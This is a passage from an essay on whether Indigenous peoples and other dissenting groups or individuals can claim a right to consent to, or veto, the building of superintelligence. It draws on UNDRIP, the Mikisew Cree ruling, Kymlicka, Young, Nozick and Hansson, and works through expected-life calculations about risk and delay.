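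Suppose a woman in the valley films her grandmother explaining which plants bring down a fever, then uploads the film to a video site. She has accepted the site's terms for herself, but she cannot consent for her people, just as one household could not sell the valley. Ordinary law gives her people little help. As Ibrahim told Obara (2026), data protection systems tend to focus on individual privacy and do not adequately protect what a community holds in common. Copyright usually does not cover very old knowledge that has no single author.

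Mongabay's *War, climate change and AI on the agenda* (2026) reports that Ibrahim's study warns of "digital extractivism", in which companies scrape medicinal knowledge, traditional stories and genetic data. Companies can no longer get prior consent for material they have already used. Article 11 of UNDRIP provides for redress in such cases, but removing one story from a trained model is much harder than returning a carving. Ibrahim asks for a way to challenge or remove false and harmful representations, which is a more modest request and probably a more practical one.

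Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of UN University call for Indigenous peoples' consent at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to revision, in a September 2026 commentary for the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*. They also want Indigenous members on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and they want AI developers to accept that communities will share some knowledge only under their own rules and will never digitise some of it.

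Governments at the July session agreed with much of this in principle. The European Union's *19th Session* (2026) statement supports respect for FPIC in AI systems that affect Indigenous peoples, and Australia's representative said that self-determination and FPIC should guide AI governance. Neither promised to stop a project that an Indigenous people refused. Albert Barume, the UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, told delegates that almost no state had taken new measures to protect those rights in recent years, according to Grist's *Indigenous leaders give the UN a roadmap for protecting their peoples*.

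### Peoples who want the technology

The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has announced a 650-megawatt data centre that would draw electricity from an idle power plant. The First Nation owns 51 per cent of the project, which reverses the usual arrangement for mines on Indigenous land. In New Zealand, leaders of 85 Māori tribal nations meet quarterly as part of an initiative on data and AI, and its organisers have written guidance for leaders to read before signing anything with a data centre developer.

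Other Indigenous peoples want to use AI. In the Katukina/Kaxinawá reserve in the Brazilian Amazon, Indigenous forest agents use it to fight deforestation. A forecasting tool from Microsoft and the nonprofit Imazon ranks the reserve among the five most at risk. Ibrahim supports such uses when the people concerned control them, but warns that drones and mapping tools can reveal sacred sites if outsiders use them without consultation.

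The right to consent includes the right to accept, so the Woodland Cree are exercising it as much as the Anacé are. Given the Woodland Cree's plans, it is a mistake to assume that all Indigenous peoples will support campaigns against superintelligence.

These rights also give a people little power to stop others from building superintelligence, though the people can keep their own land and knowledge out of it. A company that cannot build on Anacé land can build elsewhere, and a developer could remove every text in a small language from a large model's training data without making the model noticeably worse at physics.

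### A law to lift a ban

Suppose a country has banned superintelligence. Scientists later agree that building it would be safe, 70 per cent of the public approves, and the legislature votes to lift the ban. Would the people of the valley also have to consent to that law?

Ibrahim told Obara that her advice to world leaders is that no AI system, policy or infrastructure project should go ahead without free, prior and informed consent if it affects Indigenous peoples, their data or their territories. Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is just as broad, since it calls on states to seek consent for any law that may affect Indigenous peoples. A law allowing superintelligence may affect everyone alive, so on a literal reading the article covers it.

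Anaya rejected the literal reading in 2009 as unrealistic, because almost every law or administrative decision may affect Indigenous peoples along with everyone else. Under that reading, a government would have to hold special consultations before changing the rate of sales tax. He therefore limited the duty to consult to effects "not felt by others in society".

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples quotes those words for a more generous purpose, to show that a measure can require consent even if it applies to the whole society. The two positions are compatible, because a law's breadth doesn't exempt it, but a people still has to identify an interest of its own that the law affects. The Expert Mechanism starts from the people's own view of the effects and gives them a major role in judging this. It also considers earlier losses, so taking one more lake may matter a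 great deal to a people that has already lost most of its water.

Showing a distinctive effect establishes a duty to consult. For consent to be necessary, the effect must also be significant and direct. Superintelligence could have many effects, and they differ in how far Indigenous peoples would share them with everyone else:

| Possible effect | Who else would feel it | What would be distinctive for an Indigenous people |
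|---|---|---|
| New data centres, power stations and mines | Anyone living nearby | Loss of communal land, sacred places, or water for herding and fishing |
| Training on texts, recordings and images | Writers and artists everywhere | Loss of control over knowledge held in common, some of it secret |
| Warming caused by energy use | Everyone, to different degrees | In the Arctic, the loss of a way of life that depends on ice |
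| Loss of paid work | Most workers | Little, except where the work is part of the people's culture |
| Loss of political control to AI systems or their owners | Every self-governing community | Little, though some peoples would lose powers they had only just recovered |
| A disaster that kills most of humanity | Everyone | A small people might not survive as a people |
| Human extinction | Everyone | Nothing |

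Warming is a difficult case. Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, said at the July session that her homeland has no data centres but their energy use still affects it, because the ice is melting and her people can no longer live as they did. The harm is distinctive, but its connection with any one law is weak. One forecast puts data centres' demand at 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, roughly 3 per cent of the electricity the world generates now, and superintelligence would account for only part of that. If warming gave Inuit a right of consent over another country's AI law, it would give them the same right over that country's airports and steelworks. The direct-impact requirement probably rules out such a claim.

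A disaster short of extinction could harm small peoples more than large ones. If it killed three-quarters of humanity, two billion people would remain, and most large nations would still exist. But the valley would have about 1,000 adults left, perhaps too few to keep their language and institutions alive. A very small country could suffer the same harm, because it results from having a small population.

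The worst dangers are therefore mostly shared by everyone, while the clearest harms specific to Indigenous peoples come from particular mines, buildings and datasets. A legislature can deal with those harms separately, for example by lifting the ban but keeping Indigenous land and knowledge off limits unless the people concerned agree. Anaya applies the duty to consult only to the groups that a measure particularly affects, and only "in regard to their particular interests". On his account, the valley's people could insist on such terms and could refuse a provision that threatened their land, though their refusal could be overridden under the same strict test that applies to the dam. A danger they shared with everyone else would not entitle them to block the whole law.

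Article 19 would apply to a ban as well as to its repeal. If a ban left the Woodland Cree with a half-built data centre and no customers, they could complain that the legislature had damaged their main source of income without seeking their consent. A right to block the whole law could then entitle one people to keep the ban and another to defeat it.

### If the danger is shared

Anaya's limit would, oddly, let the people of the valley refuse a copper mine. It would not let them refuse a project that might kill them all, because that project might kill everyone else too. If French voters approved an experiment that could destroy both France and Belgium, the Belgians would hardly accept it just because the French faced the same risk.

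The limit makes sense if the purpose of consent is to protect people when ordinary politics does not. Millions of city voters also want to stay alive, so plenty of members of parliament will defend the valley's interest in survival, even if none defend its interest in communal grazing. But the duty also rests on self-determination, and a people's claim to govern itself does not depend on having unusual interests. Anaya's stated reason for the limit is that states could not consult separately on everything, which is a weaker reason for exempting a decision that a country might make only once. An advocate could also cite the Expert Mechanism, which says that consent is required on matters of fundamental importance to a people's survival.

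However, such an extension would also cover nuclear weapons, declarations of war and research on dangerous viruses, and a country with fifty Indigenous peoples might need fifty agreements before doing any of them. Indigenous bodies do sometimes object to projects that could have worldwide effects, as the Saami Council did to a planned experiment in the stratosphere. But the Expert Mechanism made its remark about survival while explaining Anaya's test, and it did not say that the test stops applying when the stakes are high enough. The extension is a serious moral argument with little support in existing law.

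### The Mikisew Cree and the legislature

Even a law with clearly distinctive effects on an Indigenous people may be enacted before they can challenge it. The main Canadian case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada (Governor General in Council)* (2018). The Mikisew Cree live mostly in north-eastern Alberta, on territory that contains oil sands. They joined Treaty 8 with the Crown in 1899, giving up ownership of a large area but keeping the right to hunt, trap and fish there. In 2012 the federal government introduced two bills that changed Canada's environmental protections. The Mikisew said that the changes would harm their treaty rights by letting companies build on or near many waterways without approval, and that the government should have consulted them.

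Anaya had this kind of law in mind, a general one that affects one people in particular. But seven of the nine judges found no binding duty to consult before a law passes. Four of the seven held that ministers act as legislators when they introduce bills, and that courts would violate the separation of powers if they intervened. One of the four, Justice Rowe, added that a duty to consult could make it very complicated to prepare legislation and budgets, which is close to Anaya's worry about laws that affect everyone.

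The other three, led by Justice Karakatsanis, thought the Crown must still act honourably towards Indigenous peoples when a law might harm their treaty rights, and that courts could develop other ways to protect those rights. Justice Abella and one colleague would have required consultation, because they thought the duty depended on the effect on Indigenous peoples' rights, whichever branch of government caused it.

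Article 19 supports Abella, because it mentions the adoption of laws and addresses the state as a whole. But the majority was deciding what Canada's constitution required. In 2021, after the ruling, Parliament passed an Act that commits the government to making Canadian law consistent with UNDRIP in consultation with Indigenous peoples. A similar case might go differently now, though the Act does not say that a law passed without consultation is invalid.

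Whether the government had to consult Indigenous peoples before ending a ban on superintelligence would depend largely on how the ban could be lifted. If only Parliament could repeal it, the *Mikisew* ruling would apply and the government would have no binding duty to consult first. But the ban might let a minister lift it by regulation once scientists and the public were satisfied. Law Times, a Canadian legal newspaper, notes that the court's conclusions do not cover subordinate legislation such as regulations, which counts as executive conduct. An Indigenous people whose treaty rights were at risk could then argue that the minister had to consult it, and could argue the same about a licence for a particular data centre. The duty to consult is weaker than a right of consent, but it would require the government to hear from that people before deciding.

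### Peoples in voluntary isolation

Some Indigenous peoples avoid outsiders altogether. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in India's Andaman archipelago, have driven away most of the people who tried to land there, and India forbids anyone to approach. The Expert Mechanism says that a people's decision to avoid contact can express non-consent, and that states should respect that decision and protect the people's lives by protecting their territory. The 12 proposals it agreed on in July 2026 also include stronger protection for isolated peoples.

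This works well for a logging road. Nobody can explain the road to an isolated people without breaking its isolation, and contact might kill many of its members, who have no immunity to common diseases. The government therefore cannot obtain informed consent, but it can comply by leaving the forest alone.

No government can exempt one island from a worldwide risk. If FPIC covered that risk, nobody could build superintelligence while any people remained in isolation, even if scientists were certain it was safe and every other person alive approved. The same rule would forbid coal-fired power stations, because their emissions raise the sea level around the Sentinelese's island. It would also forbid a mission to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise kill the Sentinelese along with other people, if the mission had a slight chance of making matters worse.

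Countries can always comply with the rule by not building, so it does not demand anything impossible, and some campaigners want a permanent ban anyway. But the rule would require the same ban whether the chance of disaster was one in five or one in a billion. That makes it a poor guide to what anyone should do, and is a good reason not to extend FPIC to every worldwide risk.

It is also unclear what isolated peoples have refused. Refusing contact does not in itself express a view on AI. Isolation is most plainly a demand that outsiders stay away, which applies more clearly to a mine on the people's land than to a laboratory in California. But if the laboratory built an AI that killed the Sentinelese, outsiders would have violated that demand.

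Isolated peoples would have a stronger complaint than almost anyone else. Citizens who lost a referendum on superintelligence would at least have heard the arguments and voted, and they might get the medical cures and higher pensions if the project succeeded. The Sentinelese would bear the risk without a vote and, as long as they stayed isolated, without those benefits. Most other people would not be in that position, so the Sentinelese could argue that they meet even Anaya's narrower test.

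Building superintelligence without the agreement of the Sentinelese would wrong them if it put them in serious danger. Still, their lack of consent need not always stop it, because an action can wrong someone and be the right thing to do. A fire crew may have to flood a house to save the street, though the owner of the house still has a claim against the city. But nobody could compensate the Sentinelese if superintelligence killed them, so the builders would have to justify the risk in advance. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing them would be smaller than many risks that isolated peoples already face from the outside world, but if the chance were one in five, no benefit to other people could justify it to them. Even strong public support would not help justify the risk to the Sentinelese, because they are not part of the public that gives it.

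## Which other dissenters could claim a consent right

Unlike the Sentinelese, most people who refuse superintelligence belong to the public that would decide on it. If they lose the vote, the usual answer to their objection is that they had their say. A group that claims a consent right in addition to its votes needs a reason that other losing voters don't have. Indigenous peoples can cite their self-government and their survival as peoples. Other groups might cite a distinct way of life, oppression, a long record of defeats or unusually heavy losses. Some people could cite only their refusal to accept a grave risk.

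### A distinct way of life

Liberal states give some minorities rights that other citizens lack. Britain lets Sikhs in turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet, and Quebec restricts the use of English to protect French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these group-differentiated rights. The political theorist Jacob Levy classifies the helmet rule as an exemption and Quebec's as an "external rule", because it limits what outsiders may do. A right to stop superintelligence would limit far more outsiders than Quebec's rule does.

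The best-known defence of such rights is *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), by the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka. He argues that people can choose how to live only if they have options that make sense to them, and that their culture supplies those options through its language and institutions. *Multiculturalism, Identity, and Minority Rights*, a chapter on his work, calls belonging to a culture "an important good for the individual". Members of the majority get this good without trying, because they can outvote and outbid everyone else, but a minority can lose it through decisions its members opposed. Kymlicka therefore thinks equality requires protecting minorities against outsiders' decisions, though he does not want groups to restrict their own members' freedom.

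He gives the strongest rights, including self-government, to national minorities such as the Québécois, which had their own territory and institutions before a larger state absorbed them. Immigrants mostly chose to leave their countries, so they get exemptions and help to integrate on fair terms, but not self-government. Even a national minority's powers usually end at its border, so Quebec can regulate shop signs in Montreal but not in Vancouver.

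That border is a problem for applying Kymlicka's argument to superintelligence. If a system built in California would destroy a minority's culture, his reasons for protecting the minority would apply in full, but his usual remedy, giving the minority control over its own territory, would do very little.

### Young's veto for oppressed groups

In *Polity and Group Difference* (1989), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young attacks the idea that equal citizenship requires laws that ignore differences between groups. She argues that when some groups are privileged, such laws let them mistake their own point of view for everyone's. She proposes that the public should help oppressed groups organise, that officials should have to show they have considered those groups' proposals, and that each oppressed group should have a veto over policies that affect it directly. Her examples of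 such policies are those on reproductive rights for women and the use of reservation land for Native Americans.

Past oppression alone does not qualify a group for this veto, because Young is concerned with groups that institutions still hold back. Young (2014) traces oppression to norms, habits and institutional rules that people seldom question. An oppressed group therefore need not have a matching group of deliberate oppressors, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains. A past wrong with no continuing effects might justify an apology or compensation, but Young's reasons for a veto would no longer apply.

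Critics object that the proposal treats group identities as fixed. A government would need to decide who belonged to each group, and each group would need to give one answer even if its members disagreed. Women disagree about abortion, for example, so in practice a women's veto over abortion law would belong to the women who controlled the organisation that held it.

Young replies in the later *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that critics wrongly reduce such claims to "identity politics". She defines groups by their members' position in relation to other people, so the members need not share an identity or an opinion. Stairs block all wheelchair users, for example, whatever their politics. She adds that people who speak from different social positions can improve democratic debate. This is a good argument for representation but a much weaker one for the veto. A parliament can learn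 from five disabled people with five different opinions, but a veto has to be used or not used, so four of them might have to accept the fifth one's answer.

It is also unclear who would speak for each group. The people of the valley have an assembly, but poor people and women do not. Young wanted oppressed groups to organise themselves, and with public money they might eventually build bodies that most members recognised. A body set up hurriedly to vote on superintelligence would probably attract people who already had strong views about it.

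The number of groups with a veto also matters. Young's list for the United States includes women, Black Americans, Native Americans, gay men, lesbians, working-class people, old people and disabled people. Kymlicka estimates that the groups on her list make up about 80 per cent of the population. Young limits each veto to policies that directly affect the group, which could leave few groups with a veto over any particular law, but superintelligence might directly affect them all. If a dozen groups each had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 72 per cent.

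Young limits who can qualify for her veto. She distinguishes social groups from ideological groups, such as socialists or opponents of abortion, whose members share only political or moral beliefs. Holding such beliefs, however passionately, does not by itself make people a social group, so people who agree only that nobody should build superintelligence would not get the veto.

### Repeated defeat and heavy losses

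A persistent minority has a reason to doubt the authority of decisions that keep going against it. This supports giving it more influence in general, but doesn't explain why it should be able to block superintelligence in particular. Some groups also lose regularly because they ask for things that nobody should give them, such as taking the vote away from women.

Heavy losses are more directly relevant, because majority rule is harder to defend when stakes are unequal. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision.

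But a group cannot claim a veto just because it would lose a lot. It also has to show that it is entitled to keep what it would lose, and that compensation would not be enough. In *A Disquisition on Government* (1851), the South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun argued that each major interest in a country should be able to block national decisions. He wanted above all to protect the slaveholding states. Slaveholders stood to lose heavily from abolition, but they had no right to own the people they enslaved.

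### Four groups that might refuse

Four imaginary groups show how unevenly these grounds apply:

| | Distinct way of life | Continuing oppression | Persistent defeat | Unusually heavy losses | Refusal of a grave risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A church that rejects thinking machines | Yes | Only if others still hold its members back | Probably, if it is small | Possibly, if no exemption can protect it | Only if danger is one of its reasons |
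| Workers whose occupation would disappear | Seldom | Some of them | Usually not | Yes, unless everyone else loses work too | Not simply as workers |
| A poor country with no part in the decision | Yes | Often, in Young's sense | It has no vote to lose | Quite possibly | If its people or government refuse |
| Scattered individuals who fear extinction | No | Not as a group | Not as a group | No, since everyone would die | Yes |

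The church has 20,000 members, who farm together, run their own schools and believe that only God may create a mind. Liberal states usually protect such communities through exemptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which did not affect other children's schooling. If the church mainly objects to using thinking machines, a government could similarly guarantee its members human judges, human doctors and paper tax forms.

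If the members believe it is a sin for anyone to build such a machine, no exemption will satisfy them. But a veto on that ground would impose their religion on people who do not share it, which religious freedom does not normally allow. They would have a better claim if superintelligence made their way of life impossible, for example by making land too expensive for them to farm. Kymlicka's argument about being outbid would then apply to them quite well, although he would not normally treat a church as a national minority.

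The workers are 50,000 translators. They can claim heavy losses, but they have no general right to customers, and money and retraining could make up for much of the loss. If every threatened occupation had a veto, the handloom weavers could have kept power looms out of Britain. Young's account would support some workers' claims more than others', since she counts working-class people as oppressed but would hardly say the same of highly paid surgeons.

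The translators' claim that their loss is *unusual* also depends on other people keeping their jobs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, predicts that superintelligence would take all jobs, not just 10 per cent of them. He worries that people would lose much of their sense of purpose along with their income. If he is right, the translators would suffer more than if machines replaced only translators, but they would have less claim to special treatment. They would also need it much less, because they could form a majority with everyone else who was about to lose work.

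The poor country has the best case of the four. Like Kenyans, its citizens are a people with their own state, and many such countries were once colonies. It might lose its export industries to machines whose profits it could not tax. Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that only the United States and China seem to be training the most powerful systems, so every other country is an outsider to the decision.

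International law gives such a country less than a veto. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, a state planning a dangerous activity should notify and consult the states it may affect. If they cannot agree, the planning state must take the others' interests into account but may still go ahead. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission wrote them with hazards such as dams and chemical plants in mind. A poor country might also use its say to support superintelligence, since it would have a lot to gain from cheap, excellent doctors.

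Scattered individuals fit the criteria for a consent right least well. They share no institutions or history, and they expect to lose the same things as everyone else. Yet they have the most serious reason to object, which is that other people might kill them by building superintelligence. It seems wrong to count that reason only when a church or government backs the person who gives it.

### A right that needs no group

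In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gives individuals rights that others may not violate for the sake of the public good. In his view, it is wrong to kill someone without their consent, even if it would benefit a million people. If the same holds for acts that might kill someone, such as building superintelligence, each person could claim a right to refuse it.

Nearly everything we do might kill somebody, so Nozick asks how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates the victim's rights. One answer is to set the same probability limit for every harm, but a 1 per cent chance of a bruise is much easier to accept than a 1 per cent chance of death. Another is to multiply the probability by the size of the harm and forbid anything above a certain level. Nozick points out that this doesn't fit a theory of rights, because stealing a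 penny violates the owner's rights although the harm is tiny. If small certain harms violate rights, it is hard to see why slightly larger expected harms should not.

Nozick also considers allowing risky acts as long as those responsible compensate the victims. But nobody can compensate the dead, and compensation does not remove fear. People who knew that strangers might break their arms at any moment and then pay them a fair price would still be afraid to go out. Society may therefore forbid some risky acts. If it bans someone from an ordinary activity, as when it bans a person with epilepsy from driving, Nozick thinks those who become safer should compensate that person for the disadvantage. He does not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on other people. On that principle, developers could hardly demand compensation for a ban on superintelligence, since building it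 is not an ordinary part of people's lives.

Nozick leaves the limit unsettled. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right has exceptions. Without exceptions, it would forbid ordinary activities like driving to work, for the reason Steel gave. Drivers are better off if each accepts some risk from the others in return for the freedom to impose similar risk on them.

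Hansson therefore allows people to put someone at risk if they do so within a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The requirement that she benefit separates his test from an ordinary weighing of total harms against total benefits. Suppose a factory's fumes will kill ten neighbours but its medicines will save a thousand people abroad. Weighing the totals favours the factory by 990 lives. Under Hansson's test, the arrangement would be unfair to the neighbours if they got nothing out of it, even though it saves a thousand people abroad.

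*The Ethics of Risk* (2013) adds that each person should have as much influence over the risk as everyone in her position can have without losing the benefits that justify it. This does not give each person a veto, because if anyone could stop all traffic, there would be no transport. But outvoting her is not enough to meet the test.

### Could superintelligence be fair to everyone it endangers?

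Suppose that superintelligence has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise adds ten years to each life. An 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years would have a 75 per cent chance of living 18 more, an average of 13.5. A ten-year-old who expects 72 more years would have the same chance of living 82 more, an average of 61.5. If we count only their own years, the gamble favours the 80-year-old but not the child. It would favour the child only if the risk were below about 12 per cent.

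This calculation favours superintelligence because it assumes that nothing safer could provide the ten years. In the University of Louisville's *Q&A*, Yampolskiy says that narrow AI, which does one task such as developing a drug, could provide most of the benefits people want. If narrow systems could add eight of the ten years, superintelligence would add only two, and the child should refuse any risk above about 2.4 per cent.

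Fairness is also a problem, because drivers impose similar risks on one another, whereas almost nobody can build a superintelligence. Most people would need to benefit in some other way, such as through free treatment or a share of the profits. If a developer kept the profits and sold the medicine at a price Kenyans could not afford, they would bear the risk without the benefit.

Members of the church raise a harder problem, because they might refuse the medicine even if it were free. If each person judges what counts as an advantage to her, one sincere refusal could make the system unfair, which brings back the individual veto. If other people judge it for her, they decide the question on which she disagrees with them. A government could avoid some of this conflict by offering things that people with very different beliefs can use, such as money or secure title to land. It could not avoid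 all of it, because people who had died could not use anything it offered.

Superintelligence could pass Hansson's test in principle, if the risk were very small and the benefits reached everyone. The current race among companies falls far short because developers have made no binding arrangement to share the gains with the world, most people have no influence over the risk, and nobody knows how large it is. Hansson notes that "risk" can mean the probability of an unwanted event or the expected harm from it. Anyone can estimate both for driving from accident records, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Its supporters therefore can't show that the gamble favours the child by citing a number they find plausible.

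### "Without our permission"

Some AI researchers make the individual's complaint more bluntly. In December 2025, Stuart Russell said on The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) that company heads were "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission", according to TeamDay's summary, *Stuart Russell*. He cited extinction risk estimates of 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 30 per cent from Elon Musk. Both are higher than the risk in Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, which is about 17 per cent.

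Russian roulette offers its victims nothing, whereas superintelligence might cure the diseases of the people it endangers, so the comparison leaves out the potential benefits, which are half of Hansson's question. Russell said in a written statement for the US Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if "handled well", would have enormous economic value, but he objects to pursuing it while nobody understands how to control it.

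He is less clear about whose permission developers need. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments which let private companies take this gamble were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty", as Fortune (2026) reports. Courthouse News, which carried the same interview, adds that he looks to world leaders to act together. These remarks suggest he thinks governments should protect people from the risk, not that each of eight billion people must agree to it. A government that required proof of control before allowing construction would address most of his complaint, even if some citizens still refused.

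Yampolskiy has opposed building general AI for much longer. *Unethical Research* (2016), which he wrote with Federico Pistono, describes his earlier proposal to treat AGI research as unethical because such systems could make humans unnecessary and might suffer. Under that proposal, a board of AI experts, with no role for the public, would review research proposals and try to stop any that might lead to AGI.

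His later argument is about the burden of proof. Carmakers and drug companies must show that their products are safe, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, while AI companies release what they like and expect him to explain how it will kill everyone. In the magazine *Nautilus*, Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy also demand that AI developers prove their products are safe, and they describe even "safer AI" as Russian roulette with a bullet in almost every chamber. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) agrees that would-be AGI builders should have to show that the risks are manageable, but does not conclude that governments must prohibit AGI.

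Proof of safety is different from consent, though. Patients can decline a drug that a regulator has approved, but nobody can opt out of superintelligence. Someone who refused consent because she valued human work or human government would still have a complaint, however safe the superintelligence was.

Yampolskiy doubts that anyone will ever produce the proof. In 2024 he wanted a pause until developers could show that they had control, and he expected the pause to become permanent. By September 2026 he was saying on The Great Simplification that a pause was "not enough" and that the ban must be permanent. He compares a superintelligence that never makes a serious mistake to a perpetual motion machine, and says his estimate of a more than 99 per cent chance of extinction reflects this impossibility. Most researchers put the risk far lower. If he is right, consent hardly matters, because no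 majority could justify killing everyone who voted no.

He has also argued in interviews that nobody can give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. This goes a little too far. Neither the first heart transplant patients nor their surgeons knew what would happen, but a patient can understand that the outcome is unknown and still accept the operation for herself. She can't accept it on another patient's behalf.

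### Does using AI count as agreeing?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and some defenders of AI companies take this as consent. Nobody forces people to open a chatbot, and users' subscriptions help pay for the next model. Someone who enjoys the product while complaining about its maker can look inconsistent.

Political philosophers know this argument from debates about why people must obey the state. John Locke held that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who wants to escape superintelligence does not have even that way out, because if she cancelled her subscription, the company could go on building it and she would face the same danger.

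In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons sets out when silence or inaction can count as consent. People must know they are being asked to consent, have reasonable time and an easy way to object, and not suffer badly for objecting. A chairman who asks whether anyone objects to moving a meeting to Tuesday meets these conditions. AI companies do not tell new users that signing up for a chatbot counts as approval of superintelligence, and they give users no way to accept the chatbot but object to superintelligence. Some users would also suffer for giving up the chatbot, because their employers expect them to use it.

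Accepting an AI product's terms of service isn't consent to building superintelligence. People click "I agree" without reading the terms, as Yampolskiy complained on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but even a user who read every line would be accepting terms for a product that already exists. Similarly, a passenger who buys an airline ticket accepts the risks of that flight, but she doesn't agree to let the airline test an experimental aircraft over her house, even if her fare helped pay for it.

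Use matters more in Hansson's later version of his test, because people can accept a risky practice in fact by taking advantage of what it offers. A daily chatbot user would be in a weak position to object to every risk from today's chatbots. But she has not yet had any of the advantages of superintelligence, so she can't have accepted its risks in this way. Even if a billion users knowingly agreed to those risks, they would be agreeing only for themselves, and nobody would have asked the translators, the church or most of the poor country's people.

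## When one group's refusal binds everyone

The church, the translators and the poor country could each have serious reasons to refuse superintelligence. But if any of them had a right to stop it, everyone else would have to do without it. Indigenous consent rights seldom have that effect. When the people of the valley turn down a copper mine, they keep their land, and the country can mine copper elsewhere.

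### Divisible and indivisible decisions

A decision is *divisible* if people who refuse can stay out while everyone else goes ahead, and *indivisible* if the same outcome has to hold for everyone.

| Decision | What others must give up to respect a refusal | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A helmet law | Applying it to Sikhs in turbans | Enforce it on everyone else |
| A copper mine in the valley | Mining there | Mine elsewhere or import copper |
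| Training AI on a people's stories | Using those stories | Train on other texts |
| Spraying particles to cool the planet | Doing it at all | Cut emissions and adapt to warming |
| Superintelligence | Building it anywhere | Use less powerful AI |

Respecting a refusal can be expensive even when a decision is divisible. If the valley's people refused the dam, the cities might pay more for electricity, but they could still look for it elsewhere, because the refusal would only settle what happens in the valley. Sparing the church the risk of extinction, however, would require that nobody anywhere build superintelligence.

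Superintelligence is indivisible because its dangers could harm even people who refused it. They could decline many of its benefits, as a church member could turn down a cure. If researchers made the danger negligible, a government could let church members keep their human doctors and paper forms while other people used the new system. People who refused superintelligence out of fear would then have much less reason to stop everyone else.

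### Minority protection and minority rule

Critics could build their case against a minority's consent right in steps:

1. Superintelligence endangers everyone if anyone builds it, so sparing one group means that nobody may build it.
2. A group with a consent right over building it could therefore stop everyone by refusing.
3. Its refusal would decide the question for people outside the group, including a majority that wanted the opposite.
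4. Protecting a minority means stopping others from deciding what happens to it. It does not mean letting the minority decide what happens to others.
5. A consent right over superintelligence would therefore go beyond protection and let a minority rule.
6. If citizens should have an equal say, no minority should have that power.

This argument applies only to decisions that groups cannot divide up and make separately. It does not affect the valley's right to refuse the mine, because that right covers the valley's own land.

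"Rule" is a strong word for the power a consent right gives its holder. The church could stop the country from building superintelligence, but it could not raise taxes or make anyone attend its services. Its control would also depend on what it could block. Suppose the country could build superintelligence next year, build it after ten years of tests, or never build it. If the church could block only the first plan, the majority would still choose between the other two. If it could block any plan to build, never building would be the only option left, and blocking would amount to ruling. The church would also have less power if the government could override its refusal under strict conditions, as states sometimes can with Indigenous peoples.

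The main disagreement is over whether a minority would be deciding what happens to others. Church members would say that they are deciding only whether other people may put *them* in danger. A family can object to a neighbour making fireworks in the basement of their block of flats without trying to run his life. But people who want superintelligence can make a similar argument. They want medicine for themselves and would gladly avoid endangering the church. Both sides are defending their own interests, and neither can do so without deciding for the other.

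### Building binds everyone too

People who refuse superintelligence can point out that building it also binds everyone. If 70 per cent of a country accepts it and 30 per cent refuses, one group will have to live with a result it opposed whether or not the country builds it. Binding people who disagree therefore can't be a special fault of the consent right.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't show which side should win. If the two outcomes were otherwise equal, it would be better to bind 30 people than 70. The reply is much stronger against a company that builds without any vote, since a few thousand employees would then bind eight billion people.

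To justify a veto, and not just a vote, the 30 per cent would have to show that a mistaken decision to build is worse than a mistaken decision to wait. They could point out that a decision to wait is easier to undo. But about 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year wait would mean 300 million preventable deaths.

Suppose researchers used the ten years to reduce the chance that superintelligence would kill all eight billion people. Each percentage point they removed would avoid 80 million expected deaths, so waiting would save more lives than it lost if they cut the risk by more than 3.75 points. Cutting it from 10 per cent to 5 would be enough. If the risk started at only 2 per cent, even eliminating it would not make up for the deaths caused by waiting. This calculation leaves out future generations and gives the death of a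 child the same weight as that of a 90-year-old. Most people who die in an ordinary decade are old, whereas extinction would kill the children too, so a fuller calculation would favour waiting more.

For a patient with two years to live, a ten-year wait is the same as a permanent ban. A consent right could make the wait permanent for everyone else too. A majority that has voted to wait can vote again in five years, but if a minority can refuse, the majority has to wait for the minority to change its mind. If the 30 per cent of Americans who want superhuman AI never built held a consent right, they might never agree, even after researchers had removed the danger. The fact that a decision to wait can be reversed is therefore a good argument for delaying and asking again later, but a poor argument for a permanent veto.

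### The minority that wants to build

Suppose a 45-year-old woman with motor neurone disease expects to live three more years, and superintelligence would either cure her, giving her another 40 years, or kill everyone at once. If the chance of disaster were 25 per cent, building it would raise her remaining life expectancy from three years to 30. Counting only her own years, she would gain from building it at any risk below 92.5 per cent.

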